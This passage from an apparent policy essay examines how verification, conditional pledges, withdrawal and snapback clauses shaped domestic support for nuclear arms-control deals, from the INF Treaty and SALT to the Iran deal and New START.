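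In late August 1987 the Americans reduced their demands to challenge inspections at only a few facilities, data exchanges and regular visits to missile sites. The final treaty limited inspectors to specified locations. Reagan told the Senate that this limit would protect forces outside the treaty and other sensitive intelligence and defence facilities.

The administration said publicly that the total ban had made the tougher inspections unnecessary, since no missile factories or launch sites would be left to inspect. This was partly true, for the reasons above, but it did not address the possibility of a secret factory, which was the best argument for "anywhere, anytime" inspections. A simpler explanation is that Washington did not want Soviet inspectors in its own secret sites. The dates fit both explanations, since Moscow accepted the worldwide ban in July and made further offers on inspection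 in August. The objections from the FBI and the CIA suggest that secrecy mattered more.

American officials disagreed about what the Soviet offers meant. Glitman thought that Moscow was making them partly for propaganda and would not have carried out everything it proposed. Jack Matlock, then ambassador in Moscow, saw the new Soviet position as a symbol of growing trust that made the treaty possible. Washington never tested the most far-reaching offers, so nobody can know which of them was right.

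The retreat was politically awkward for Reagan. He had attacked Jimmy Carter's SALT II treaty for inadequate verification, and now his own government was asking for less access than Moscow said it would give. James Hackett of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that the new arrangements did not guarantee Soviet compliance. Senator Orrin Hatch, normally a loyal Reagan ally, predicted an outcry for stronger measures.

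### The fight in the Senate

The negotiators kept a core group of interested senators involved throughout the talks, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2012). In the last days at Geneva, the Soviets wanted to open any container large enough for the smallest stage of a Pershing missile, but would not give the Americans the same right for the SS-20. Glitman, the American negotiator, did not think Congress would accept such unequal rights. He picked up his books and walked out, and his Soviet counterpart followed him and conceded.

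Conservative critics focused on cheating. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), written for the Heritage Foundation, had argued that past Soviet violations made verification perhaps the most critical part of any new treaty. When hearings opened in January 1988, Senator Jesse Helms called the treaty "an engraved invitation to cheat" (*Ratifications of I.N.F. pact begin*, in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past).

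Helms also made a more specific charge, that Moscow had misled the United States about how many of the missiles it had. Time's *Missiles INF Faces a Final Hurdle* describes him handing Shultz a classified document that he said showed this. The charge pointed to a real weakness in the inspections. If the Soviet Union had left some SS-20s off its list, Americans could have watched it destroy every declared missile without learning about the others.

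Some of Helms's other arguments were weaker. He complained that the treaty did not require either side to dismantle its warheads, but officials answered that Washington itself had insisted on this so that it could reuse the nuclear material and keep Soviet inspectors away from American warhead designs. He even claimed that Gorbachev had no authority to sign because he was a party official and not a member of the government.

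The administration usually answered that the treaty had the most stringent verification in history. That was true, but it was not a high standard, because earlier US-Soviet treaties had relied mainly on satellites and other national technical means. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave senators a better answer when he called the treaty "militarily sufficient and adequately verifiable". Adequate verification was the looser standard that Reagan's own officials had once criticised, but it was useful against Helms because a few hidden SS-20s, which the Soviets could not flight-test, would have added little to an arsenal that already included thousands of long-range warheads.

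Crowe was also a good endorser, since few senators could accuse the country's most senior military officer of being soft on Moscow.

In May, senators voted 89 to 9 against Helms's proposal to let the United States leave the treaty if either side had given false information, according to Voteview (1988), a database of congressional votes. Two days earlier, they had voted 81 to 13 to set aside an amendment that would have delayed ratification until the president certified the Soviet SS-20 figures (Voteview, 1988). A proposal to exempt conventional cruise missiles won 28 votes. More senators were willing to change the treaty to save an American weapon than to delay it over possible cheating. Some senators may have shared Helms's suspicions but voted against him because his amendments could have forced the two governments to renegotiate.

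Some of the Senate's work was obstruction, but its committees also found flaws that the administration had missed. Shultz had to go back to Geneva to settle them with the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The two governments put the fixes into an exchange of notes and an agreed minute, which the Senate insisted should be as binding as the treaty.

Democrats, who controlled the Senate, then pushed for a vote before Reagan met Gorbachev in Moscow. In return they got a condition that no president could change the treaty's agreed meaning without the Senate's approval. On May 27, 1988, only Helms, three other Republicans and one conservative Democrat voted against ratification, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. Even optimistic supporters had expected about ten votes against.

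### Inspections or reputation?

A rival explanation is that Reagan won support for the treaty because of his hawkish reputation and would have done about as well with weaker inspections. Goldfien cites the historian Melvyn Leffler, who wrote that Reagan's reputation for toughness gave him a flexibility that other American politicians lacked. Goldfien also points to opinion polls, in which approval of Carter's Soviet policy had fallen as he sought cooperation, while approval of Reagan's rose sharply once he began to engage with Moscow. Gorbachev wrote after Reagan's death that the president's most important quality was that he had the trust of the American people.

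Reagan's retreat on inspections supports this explanation. If senators had been voting mainly on how strict the inspections were, he should have lost support when he weakened them, but almost every Republican stayed with him. Carter would probably have lost more support for the same retreat.

Reagan's reputation did not persuade everyone. Helms shared his view of communism but still attacked the treaty, mainly over Soviet cheating. Senators who supported the treaty needed a public answer to that charge, and pointing to the 30 Americans who would live outside the factory gates was much stronger than saying "I trust the president." Reagan's reputation may have brought in most of the conservative votes, while the inspections made those votes easier to defend.

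Other reasons to support the treaty had little to do with either explanation. The Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Both parties wanted a treaty in an election year, according to The Foreign Service Journal. Gorbachev was also popular. Goldfien cites a late 1987 poll in which twice as many Americans viewed him favourably as unfavourably. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a prominent conservative and former ambassador to the United Nations, had doubts about the treaty but told senators that rejecting it would make Europeans fear that the United States had become ungovernable.

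The treaty received 93 votes, 27 more than it needed. It would probably have passed with somewhat weaker inspections, but we cannot tell from the vote whether it would have passed with none.

### How the cover wore out

The treaty banned the missiles permanently, but the right to inspect lasted only 13 years and ended in 2001. Glitman said that experts chose this period because the missiles would be obsolete by the end of it, even if the Soviets secretly kept making them. That reasoning made sense for the SS-20 but did not cover a new missile.

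In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, and repeated the charge every year through 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Russia denied it. American inspectors had been gone for 13 years, so Washington had to rely on its own intelligence, much of which it could not publish. Continued inspections might not have caught the missile, because inspectors could visit only listed sites, and the monitors at Votkinsk had been looking for ballistic missiles, not cruise missiles.

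Russia's reasons for keeping the treaty had also changed. Russia Matters links Russia's new weapons to American missile defences and to a shift in Europe's military balance towards NATO since the Cold War.

Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russia's violation and the buildup of forces by China, which had never signed. The withdrawal took effect on August 2, 2019. For five years the United States had kept to the ban while accusing Russia of breaking it, much as Reagan's critics had feared. Fear of embarrassment could hardly have made Reagan worry about a violation that the United States announced in 2014, 25 years after he left office and ten years after he died.

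## Terms that bind only if the rival complies

A leader may fear being stuck with an agreement that the rival has broken, as the United States was with the INF Treaty after 2014. That leader can ask for terms that release the country if the rival cheats. Inspections help establish whether the rival has cheated. The terms determine what the leader may do next, how fast, and whether the deal can recover.

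### What one-sided cooperation costs a leader

Leaders have good reason to fear cooperating when their rival does not. In *When Doves Cry*, Colaresi (2004) studied leaders of rival states from 1950 to 1990 using event history analysis, a statistical method, to estimate what raised or lowered their risk of losing office. He defined doves as leaders who offered a rival cooperation and got none back. They were more likely to lose power than leaders who took a harder line, and Colaresi considered the evidence strong.

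Historical data cannot fully exclude other explanations. A leader might make concessions because the economy is weak, then lose the next election for the same reason. Davies and Johns (2016), in *The domestic consequences of international over-cooperation*, avoided this problem with a survey experiment in Britain. Respondents judged how their government had dealt with a country that was starting to acquire nuclear weapons and seemed to threaten Britain. Successful policies were generally more popular than failed ones, but respondents forgave a failed hawkish policy more readily than a failed inducement. Davies and Johns think this helps explain why governments avoid offering inducements at all.

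Neither study examined whether leaders suffer less if they can take the concession back. A condition should help, because it limits how long a failed concession harms the country. It probably cannot remove the embarrassment of having made the concession. Some doves seem to manage the risk through timing instead. Goldfien cites research suggesting that they pursue diplomacy with rivals when they are comfortably ahead in the polls.

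### Devices that limit the risk

Equal limits let a leader answer the complaint that they gave up more than the rival did. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze missile launchers near their existing numbers, which left the Soviet Union with more of them, and Congress asked that future treaties not leave the United States with less. SALT II therefore set equal limits, starting at a combined total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers for each country, as Mayhew and colleagues record. Equal limits are easy to defend at home, but they don't suit countries with different forces or enemies, and a government below the limit may start to treat it as a target.

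Phased steps address the charge that one country will disarm first and find out later whether the other was serious. Each side takes a step and checks the other's before continuing. But the deal can stall at every stage. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium production while the United States supplied fuel oil and arranged for two new power reactors. The oil often arrived late because Congress was reluctant to pay for it, and the reactors fell years behind schedule. The agreement collapsed after Washington accused North Korea in 2002 of a secret uranium programme.

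A government can also refuse to be bound until particular rivals have ratified. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is an extreme case, because it needs ratification by 44 named states. Several of them, including the United States and China, have never ratified it, so it is still not in force. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, a report for the United Nations disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Patton and Podvig (2025) note that members cannot make full use of the treaty's verification provisions until it enters into force. The condition that protects each government from being bound alone therefore also limits the evidence that might reassure it.

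Withdrawal clauses are meant to ease the fear of being trapped in an agreement. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Each government judges this for itself, so it can leave even if the rival has complied. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited. When a president cites a withdrawal clause to reassure hawks at home, it also reminds the rival that the next president could use it.

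Suspension is milder than withdrawal, since a government stops carrying out some or all of its obligations but stays in the treaty. It suits a leader whose critics object to complying while the rival cheats, and the treaty can in principle be revived. Russia suspended New START in 2023, and both Russia and the United States then said they would respect its numerical limits. But Patton and Podvig observe that these promises were hard to verify because both countries had stopped the inspections and data exchanges. Governments may find it easiest to suspend the activities that reassure the other side.

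When a deal lifts sanctions in exchange for restraint, critics worry that the sanctions will be impossible to rebuild. "Snapback" restores them automatically, without a new vote that the rival's friends could block. But it can also end the whole deal over a partial breach, as in the Iran case.

In the loosest arrangement, one state offers on its own to hold back for as long as its rival does the same. Some proposals for AI limits take this form. A leader accused of disarming unilaterally can reply that the country is free to resume at any time. The rival knows this too, so it cannot count on the restraint lasting. Washington and Moscow each promised to observe the unratified SALT II treaty as long as the other did. Reagan abandoned it in 1986, citing Soviet violations.

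### Kennedy's pledge on testing

On June 10, 1963, John F. Kennedy announced in a speech at American University in Washington that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He said the declaration was no substitute for a treaty but that he hoped it would help achieve one.

Kennedy had a reason to attach a condition. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union abruptly began a large series of tests that must have taken months to prepare. The United States did not start an atmospheric series until the following April. Critics of another informal halt could say that the Soviet Union had already fooled the United States once.

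The 1963 pledge was much safer than it sounded. Kennedy gave up little, because the United States had finished its own atmospheric series in November 1962 and the pledge still allowed underground tests. He would also have known quickly if the Soviet Union had resumed atmospheric testing, because the radioactive debris drifts across borders and the United States could detect it without Soviet permission.

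Eight weeks later, the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They had failed to agree on the number of on-site inspections for a complete ban, and they relied on national technical means to monitor this partial one. The pledge may have helped by showing that Kennedy was serious, but he announced high-level talks in Moscow in the same speech, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

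Eight weeks is too short to show whether such a promise can last. Taken literally, Kennedy's depended on what all "other states" did, so any one of them could end it by testing. It would have lapsed in October 1964, when China, which had not signed the treaty, exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere. The United States stayed in the treaty, which did not require countries outside it to refrain from testing.

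### A pledge that the United States did not match

Mikhail Gorbachev tried something similar in 1985, when he announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from August 6 until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a UNIDIR study of unilateral initiatives (Bidgood and Revill 2026), reports that the United States carried out more than 20 tests over the next 19 months. It also reports that Gorbachev renewed the halt several times anyway and ended it only after an American test in February 1987.

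American officials refused for several reasons. Many remembered 1961 and distrusted any halt without verification. The United States was also modernising its nuclear forces, while the Soviet programme had slowed, and Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had already finished their tests. Gorbachev made things worse by informing Reagan only a day before he told the world. Jack Matlock later called this the usual Soviet procedure when no agreement was expected.

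Gorbachev chose not to use the condition in his offer, so it did not protect him as Kennedy's would have protected Kennedy. An American president who kept such a promise for 19 months while the Soviet Union tested would have been in serious trouble. Goldfien's explanation is that leaders who do not face voters are much freer to act on dovish preferences. Gorbachev had also replaced senior foreign policy officials with people closer to his views.

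Bidgood and Revill think his restraint did help to revive discussion of testing limits, which led to joint experiments in measuring tests in 1988 and the ratification of two older testing treaties in 1990. These gains came after the moratorium had ended, and would have been little use to a leader who needed to show voters quick results.

### The initiatives of 1991

In August 1991, Communist hardliners tried and failed to overthrow Gorbachev. The Soviet Union was breaking up, with thousands of tactical nuclear weapons spread across its territory. These were short-range arms meant for the battlefield or for use at sea. A treaty would have taken years. On September 27, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched tactical weapons and remove all tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took bombers off alert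 and asked Moscow to take comparable steps.

Gorbachev answered on October 5 with similar measures. Bush and the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, each added more in January 1992. Koch, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calls Bush's measures "unilateral-reciprocal" because the United States would act on its own but challenged the other side to follow. This was a weaker condition than Kennedy's, since Bush did not promise to reverse course if Moscow failed to respond. He could accept this weaker condition partly because many of the weapons had lost their purpose. Short-range missiles in West Germany, for example, had been meant for a war with a Warsaw Pact that no longer existed.

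The results came quickly. By the end of the day after Bush's speech, all American bombers were off alert for the first time in more than 30 years, according to Koch (2012). The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear threats, says perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons were withdrawn from service and calls these the deepest reductions in nuclear arsenals to date.

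Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, describe a choice between speed and durability. The pledges were not legally binding and included no data exchange or verification. Gorbachev had also proposed talks on a binding, verifiable treaty covering tactical weapons, but the United States was not ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon ceased to exist.

More than three decades later, the American pledge is easier to check than the Russian one. Patton and Podvig are certain that the United States removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships, because anyone can follow American military planning and purchasing in public documents. They think Russia did so too, but they are much less confident because its processes are more secret. An American president defending the bargain today could prove American compliance far more easily than the Russian compliance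 that critics care about.

### Showing restraint without a treaty

Patton and Podvig propose a partial remedy, which they call "demonstrative verification". A state makes a clear public commitment, publishes a procedure for proving that it complies, and then carries out the procedure alone, so that outsiders can check the results with commercial satellites and other public tools.

The main example is a state that promises to keep no more than 100 missiles in its 300 silos. It publishes the location of every silo. It also makes a secret list of 200 empty ones and publishes a scrambled version of each entry, called a hash. The hash hides the entry's contents, but the state cannot change the entry later without others being able to tell.

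Every six months, a public source of random numbers, such as a lottery draw, picks two entries from the list. The state reveals them, which helps expose any silo listed twice. A second random draw picks one of the two silos for a demonstration the next day. The state might leave the silo's cover open long enough for satellites to photograph it, since nobody would normally leave a nuclear missile exposed to the weather. Or it might broadcast the opening live, after painting a pattern on the ground that satellites could find later.

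Repeated demonstrations are more likely to expose cheating than a single one. Suppose the state had 150 missiles in place and had falsely listed 50 loaded silos as empty. Each draw would have a one in four chance of selecting a loaded silo, and the chance of selecting at least one over two years would be about 68 percent. The state could empty silos before each demonstration and refill them afterwards, but Patton and Podvig calculate that this would take 100 loading and unloading operations every six months, which would be hard to hide. The one-day gap between selection and demonstration looks less secure, because they estimate that removing the warheads takes several hours and removing the missile takes several more. A shorter gap might be wiser.

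The method cannot show that a state has no missiles outside the listed silos. It also depends on the rival's willingness to look. In January 2019, Russia displayed what it said was the missile at the centre of the INF dispute, but the United States and most of its allies stayed away. They argued that seeing the missile on a stand would not show how far it could fly.

A state that demonstrates its own restraint gives political cover mainly to its rival's leader, who can show sceptics at home that the state is keeping its word. To get cover in return, it needs the rival to demonstrate its restraint too. A conditional pledge could require this, with each side observing a limit only while the other keeps proving that it does. By outside estimates, China had loaded only about 30 of some 350 new silos. Patton and Podvig suggest that it could use the method to show that most were empty. China might,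 however, prefer to keep its rivals uncertain about how many are loaded.

### The Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement is the hardest test of these ideas because it combined strict inspections with an unusually strong penalty clause. When Barack Obama announced it, he said it was built on verification, not trust.

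Uranium has to be enriched, which means raising its share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, before it can fuel most power stations or a bomb. For 15 years, the deal capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons, and its stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. The longer period was meant to give other governments time to respond if Iran cheated.

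Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could visit the enrichment plants daily. They would also monitor the supply of uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and, for 20 years, the manufacture of key parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. To cheat in secret, Iran would have needed a hidden supply chain as well as a hidden plant. Most sanctions relief began only in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first agreed steps.

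Opponents focused on sites that Iran had not declared. If Iran refused access to one, the dispute could take up to 24 days to resolve. Some of Obama's own officials had earlier talked of inspections "anytime, anywhere", so he faced the same awkward comparison as Reagan had in 1987. The administration replied that traces of uranium would remain detectable long after 24 days. This answered the objection well for work with nuclear material, but less well for other weapons research, such as computer modelling.

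The deal's snapback provision was a response to the charge that Iran could take the sanctions relief and then cheat. Normally, new United Nations sanctions need a vote in the Security Council, where Russia or China could veto them. Under snapback, any of the other participating governments could notify the Council of serious Iranian non-compliance, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States, Britain or France could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return. Iran stated in return that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its commitments.

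These protections won over few opponents in Congress. In March 2015, before the deal was finished, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". To block the deal under the review law that Congress passed that spring, opponents had to pass a resolution of disapproval in both houses and then override Obama's veto with a two-thirds majority in each. On September 10, 58 senators, including every Republican and four Democrats, voted to move the resolution forward, two short of the 60 needed. The deal survived with the support of 42 senators, whereas a treaty would have needed 67.

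Verification probably helped to hold those 42 together, and the snapback let them say what would happen if Iran cheated. But many of them would have backed the deal anyway out of party loyalty to Obama, and no Republican senator used the political cover to support it.

On May 8, 2018, Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal and reimposed American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. Trump criticised the inspections, but he also objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region. Clean inspection reports could not resolve those last two objections. The deal's conditions protected the United States against Iranian cheating, but Iran had no comparable protection against a change of president in Washington.

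Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits in stages, saying it would return to them if it got the promised economic benefits. By 2021 it was enriching to 60 percent and had cut back the inspectors' access. Iran was now using conditional compliance to apply pressure, and each step made it harder for an American leader to defend rejoining the agreement.

The United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members objected, mainly arguing that a country that had left the deal could not use its provisions. Five years later, Britain, France and Germany had a much stronger claim. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the right to use snapback was due to expire in October. The three governments started the process on August 28. A resolution to keep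 the sanctions lifted got only four votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of September, although Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

Ten years after its designers wrote it, the snapback worked as they intended, and Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from coming back. But it did not bring Iran back into compliance, and Iran later cancelled an arrangement it had made that September to resume inspections.

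### When a false alarm can end a deal

Iran mostly kept to the deal's main limits in its first years. In 2016 the IAEA twice found that it had more than the permitted 130 tonnes of heavy water, a material used in some reactors that can produce plutonium. The largest excess was under one tonne, and Iran shipped the surplus abroad. If every breach had triggered snapback, the agreement could have ended in its first year over an amount with no military importance.

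The more strictly a promise depends on the rival's compliance, the more damage a mistake can do. Suppose two governments each review the other's behaviour twice a year, and each review has a 2 percent chance of finding a violation that did not happen. If any finding of a violation ends the deal, its chance of surviving the 40 reviews held over ten years is 0.98^40, or about 45 percent, even though both sides comply throughout.

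If an independent second check before anyone acts wrongly confirmed only one false alarm in ten, the deal's chance of lasting would rise to about 92 percent. But if the check also failed to confirm one real violation in ten, detection would fall from 90 percent to 81 percent, and the distrustful legislator in the earlier calculation would need to be 35 percent sure of the rival, up from 28 percent. The trust needed would be higher still, because a second check takes time that a cheater could use.

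Retaliation can also outlast the mistake that started it. Under the strategy game theorists call "tit for tat", a government copies its rival's last move. If it wrongly believes the rival has cheated, it breaks a limit in response. The rival sees a real violation and retaliates, and the two can go on trading violations until one lets an offence pass, which a leader accused of weakness will find hard to do.

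Because judging compliance is partly political, a government that wants to leave an agreement can also cite weak evidence of a violation as its reason. Mayhew and colleagues conclude from the INF dispute that governments should raise concerns early and, where possible, in confidence, because positions harden once an accusation is public.

That is sensible advice for keeping a deal alive, but risky for a dove to follow. In 2016 the Obama administration agreed to buy 32 tonnes of Iran's heavy water, which helped Iran stay under its limit, and Republican leaders accused it of subsidising the Iranian nuclear programme. If the administration had arranged the purchase in secret, Republicans could also have accused it of covering up a violation.

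## Did verification win votes? Four nuclear agreements compared

The INF Treaty and the Iran deal both had strict inspections, but 93 senators voted for the treaty and only 42 backed the deal. Inspections alone therefore do not determine how much Senate support an agreement gets. Comparing agreements that presidents with different reputations reached through similar negotiations is a useful way to see how much inspections help win votes.

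Kreps and colleagues tested their theory of the ratification premium on two pairs of nuclear agreements with Moscow. In each pair, a Republican president got the earlier agreement approved with little trouble, while a Democrat had to bargain hard over the later one. The researchers chose the cases to study concessions on defence spending, but the cases also show how much senators cared about verification.

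| Agreement | President | Monitoring | Senate vote | Defence concessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Nixon | Satellites and other national technical means | 88–2 | A submarine and a bomber that Nixon already wanted |
| SALT II (1979) | Carter | National technical means, weakened by losses in Iran | None held | A budget increase of around 4 percent |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | George W. Bush | None of its own | 95–0 | None of note |
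| New START (2010) | Obama | 18 inspections a year and data exchanges | 71–26 | About $85 billion for nuclear modernisation |

### Nixon and SALT I

SALT I consisted of two agreements that Nixon signed in Moscow in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. The Interim Agreement barred both countries for five years from building additional launchers for long-range missiles. Neither provided for on-site inspection. The Senate approved the treaty 88 to 2. Nixon sent the Interim Agreement to both houses as an executive agreement, and it passed 88 to 2 in the Senate and 329 to 7 in the House.

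Kreps and colleagues found that worry about Soviet cheating was not widespread in Congress. The terms of SALT I helped because they limited launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, would not have supported a ban on multiple warheads anyway.

Nixon still tried to placate the hawks. Before leaving for Moscow he told an aide, Alexander Haig, to reassure influential conservatives that "the President is not being taken in" and that the military supported him. When the defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs belatedly demanded new weapons, he agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later said the administration had been "determined to do" this anyway. Haig expected trouble from right-wing Republicans but thought they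 had "nowhere else to go".

The most important senator was Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat who proposed the amendment asking for equal limits in the next treaty. Nixon supported the amendment, and Jackson accepted a promise to deal with the Soviet lead in launchers later, though he was much less patient with Jimmy Carter, the next Democratic president.

### Carter's search for a hawk

Jimmy Carter had promised in his inaugural address to move towards eliminating nuclear weapons, and he had cancelled the B-1 bomber. Two days after the 1978 midterm elections, Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for his National Security Council, calculated that a SALT II treaty would need the votes of 20 of the 24 undecided senators.

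Carter looked for someone to endorse SALT II. To please Jackson, the administration gave one of his protégés, General Edward Rowny, a place on the negotiating team. Rowny resigned just before Carter signed the treaty in June 1979, and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. The next candidate was Howard Baker, the Senate's Republican leader, who had helped Carter pass the Panama Canal treaties. But Baker was planning to run for president, and he came out against SALT II on June 27.

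That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on military matters. White House aides thought he might be one of the few people who could counter Jackson. Nunn had some concerns about verification, but he mainly wanted a bigger defence budget. In August he and two colleagues asked for real increases of at least 4 to 5 percent, rather than the 3 percent Carter had requested. Carter resisted at first, conceded part of the increase in October and announced around 4 percent in December. He said later that Nunn had used the treaty "in a legitimate fashion" to extract the money.

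Stricter inspections would not have satisfied this demand. The concession also risked opposition from the other side, because three senators had written to Carter in March urging him not to build up weapons that the treaty did not cover. The model by Kreps and colleagues does not include legislators who would turn against a treaty because of the concessions the president made to win support for it.

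Verification did hurt Carter in other ways. After the Iranian revolution in early 1979, the United States lost two listening posts near the Soviet border that had picked up telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends back during a test flight. Telemetry helped show what a missile could do, which mattered because SALT II allowed each side only one new type of land-based long-range missile and limited changes to existing ones. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said it would take about a year to recover enough capability to verify the treaty. China agreed to host replacement posts, but the arrangement was secret, so Carter could not use it to reassure the public.

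That October, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that SALT II would, overall, make the Soviet forces it covered easier to monitor. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 9 votes to 6 in November, but John Glenn, a Democrat, voted against it because of concerns about verification.

By then Carter had also lost time over a Soviet army brigade in Cuba. It had been there since the early 1960s, but in August 1979 an argument inside the government about whether it was a combat unit became public. The brigade had nothing to do with SALT II, but many people saw an intelligence failure and asked how a government that had overlooked soldiers so close to Florida could keep track of missiles in Siberia. The comparison was poor, because a satellite can identify a missile silo much more easily than the purpose of a brigade. The controversy still drew more attention to verification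 and delayed the hearings.

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December. Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote, and the Senate never held one. Kreps and colleagues cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who believes the treaty would have passed in mid to late August. This is possible, but as late as December 17 Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to Carter that America's military position was slipping.

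### The Moscow Treaty passes without inspections

George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty was three pages long. Kucia reports in *Senate Endorses Nuclear Reductions Treaty; Duma Delays* that it added no means of verification, set no timetable before the final deadline and did not require either country to destroy anything. The Senate approved it on March 6, 2003, with 95 senators in favour, none against and five not voting, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress* (2003). A table in Kreps and colleagues instead gives the vote as 94–0 in 2002.

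Most of the complaints about verification came from Democrats. John Kerry called the treaty "as flimsy a treaty as the Senate has ever considered". His amendment to add verification measures lost by 50 votes to 45, and he voted for the treaty anyway. Joe Biden helped defeat the amendment after the White House accepted some conditions the Foreign Relations Committee had written. He thought the cuts did not go far enough but were "better than nothing". Senators who wanted fewer nuclear weapons had little reason to reject a reduction from a Republican president, even if they could not verify it.

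Republicans praised the Moscow Treaty for its lack of verification rules. *Verification, GOP style* (2010), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, collects their speeches. Jon Kyl of Arizona called the treaty "a masterstroke" and was glad to be rid of the monitoring provisions in earlier treaties. No senator voted against it. The day after the vote, Bush (2003) said in *Statement on Senate Ratification of the Moscow Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reductions* that it would help to end Cold War suspicion. He told Americans that they could now trust Moscow, whereas Reagan had told them that they did not need to.

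The senators had some excuse, because the START inspections were still going on, even though they could not confirm the new limit. The United States also wanted Russia's goodwill at the United Nations in the weeks before the Iraq war. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves U.S.-Russian Treaty to Cut Some Nuclear Weapons* described the vote as a signal of support to Russia.

### New START and the $85 billion

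The Obama administration expected New START to pass as smoothly as Bush's Moscow Treaty had. Its terms were no more drastic. The limit of 1,550 deployed warheads was lower than the Moscow Treaty's 1,700 to 2,200, but New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, so by some counts the Moscow Treaty cut more. Obama also offered a new inspection system, with 18 visits a year.

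Opponents of New START criticised its inspections. START had allowed more visits and had let Americans stay at the Votkinsk missile factory until 2009, which New START did not permit. Paula DeSutter, who had run verification at Bush's State Department, spent the summer of 2010 arguing that the new system was too weak, although in 2007 she had said that detailed lists of weapons and verification measures were no longer necessary.

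Kyl and many of his colleagues also changed their positions. Of the 26 senators who voted against New START, 15 had voted for the Moscow Treaty. Those 15 had accepted a treaty from Bush with no inspections of its own, then rejected one from Obama with 18 inspections a year. The amount of verification alone therefore doesn't explain their votes.

Senators had respectable reasons to be warier in 2010. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, and START had expired in December 2009, so its inspections were no longer available as a backup. But the expiry was also an argument for New START. Richard Lugar, a Republican who supported the new treaty, pointed out that without it the United States would have no inspectors in Russia.

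Much of the criticism was about Obama himself. Michael McFaul, who worked on his National Security Council, told Kreps that Bush could have relied on "trust us", but that legislators doubted whether Obama had made the best deal he could. Senator Jeff Sessions said that people who wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons would not negotiate effectively. The treaty's eighteen inspections a year could not address these concerns about Obama's aims.

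To win Republican votes, Obama promised $80 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear weapons complex when he sent New START to the Senate in May 2010. Republicans had largely left the negotiating to Senator Jon Kyl, and administration officials contacted him at least 30 times. After Republicans gained seats in the November midterms, Obama added another $4.1 billion, bringing the total to about $85 billion, but Kyl still withdrew his support that month.

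Obama kept the offer of money open and won the endorsement of another senator, Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican. He also had help from outside the Senate, including an article by secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents. He needed at least nine Republican votes and got 13.

It is hard to say how much of the $85 billion was added to win ratification. Obama accepted that the weapons complex needed some modernisation, though he said the sum was more than he would have preferred. The extra $4.1 billion is easier to connect to the vote. Kyl's behaviour also doesn't fit the model well, in which an endorser who gets a high enough price endorses the agreement. A senator can keep asking for more and then vote no, and by then the president may need the same promises to win over someone else.

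### What follows about verification

The Moscow Treaty shows that an agreement can win approval without inspections of its own, but not that senators would accept one the United States could not monitor at all. The United States monitored Russian forces by satellite in all four cases, and START inspections were still under way in 2003.

New START passed, but Obama thought he needed to offer money as well as inspections. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that inspections are not enough for a president whom senators distrust. The nuclear test ban treaty is a clearer example, because the Senate rejected it in 1999 even though it came with a worldwide monitoring system.

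These votes don't show that inspections lose support, even though the treaty with none did best. Presidents who expect skeptical senators have more reason to negotiate strict inspections, so a simple comparison could make inspections look harmful even if they won votes.

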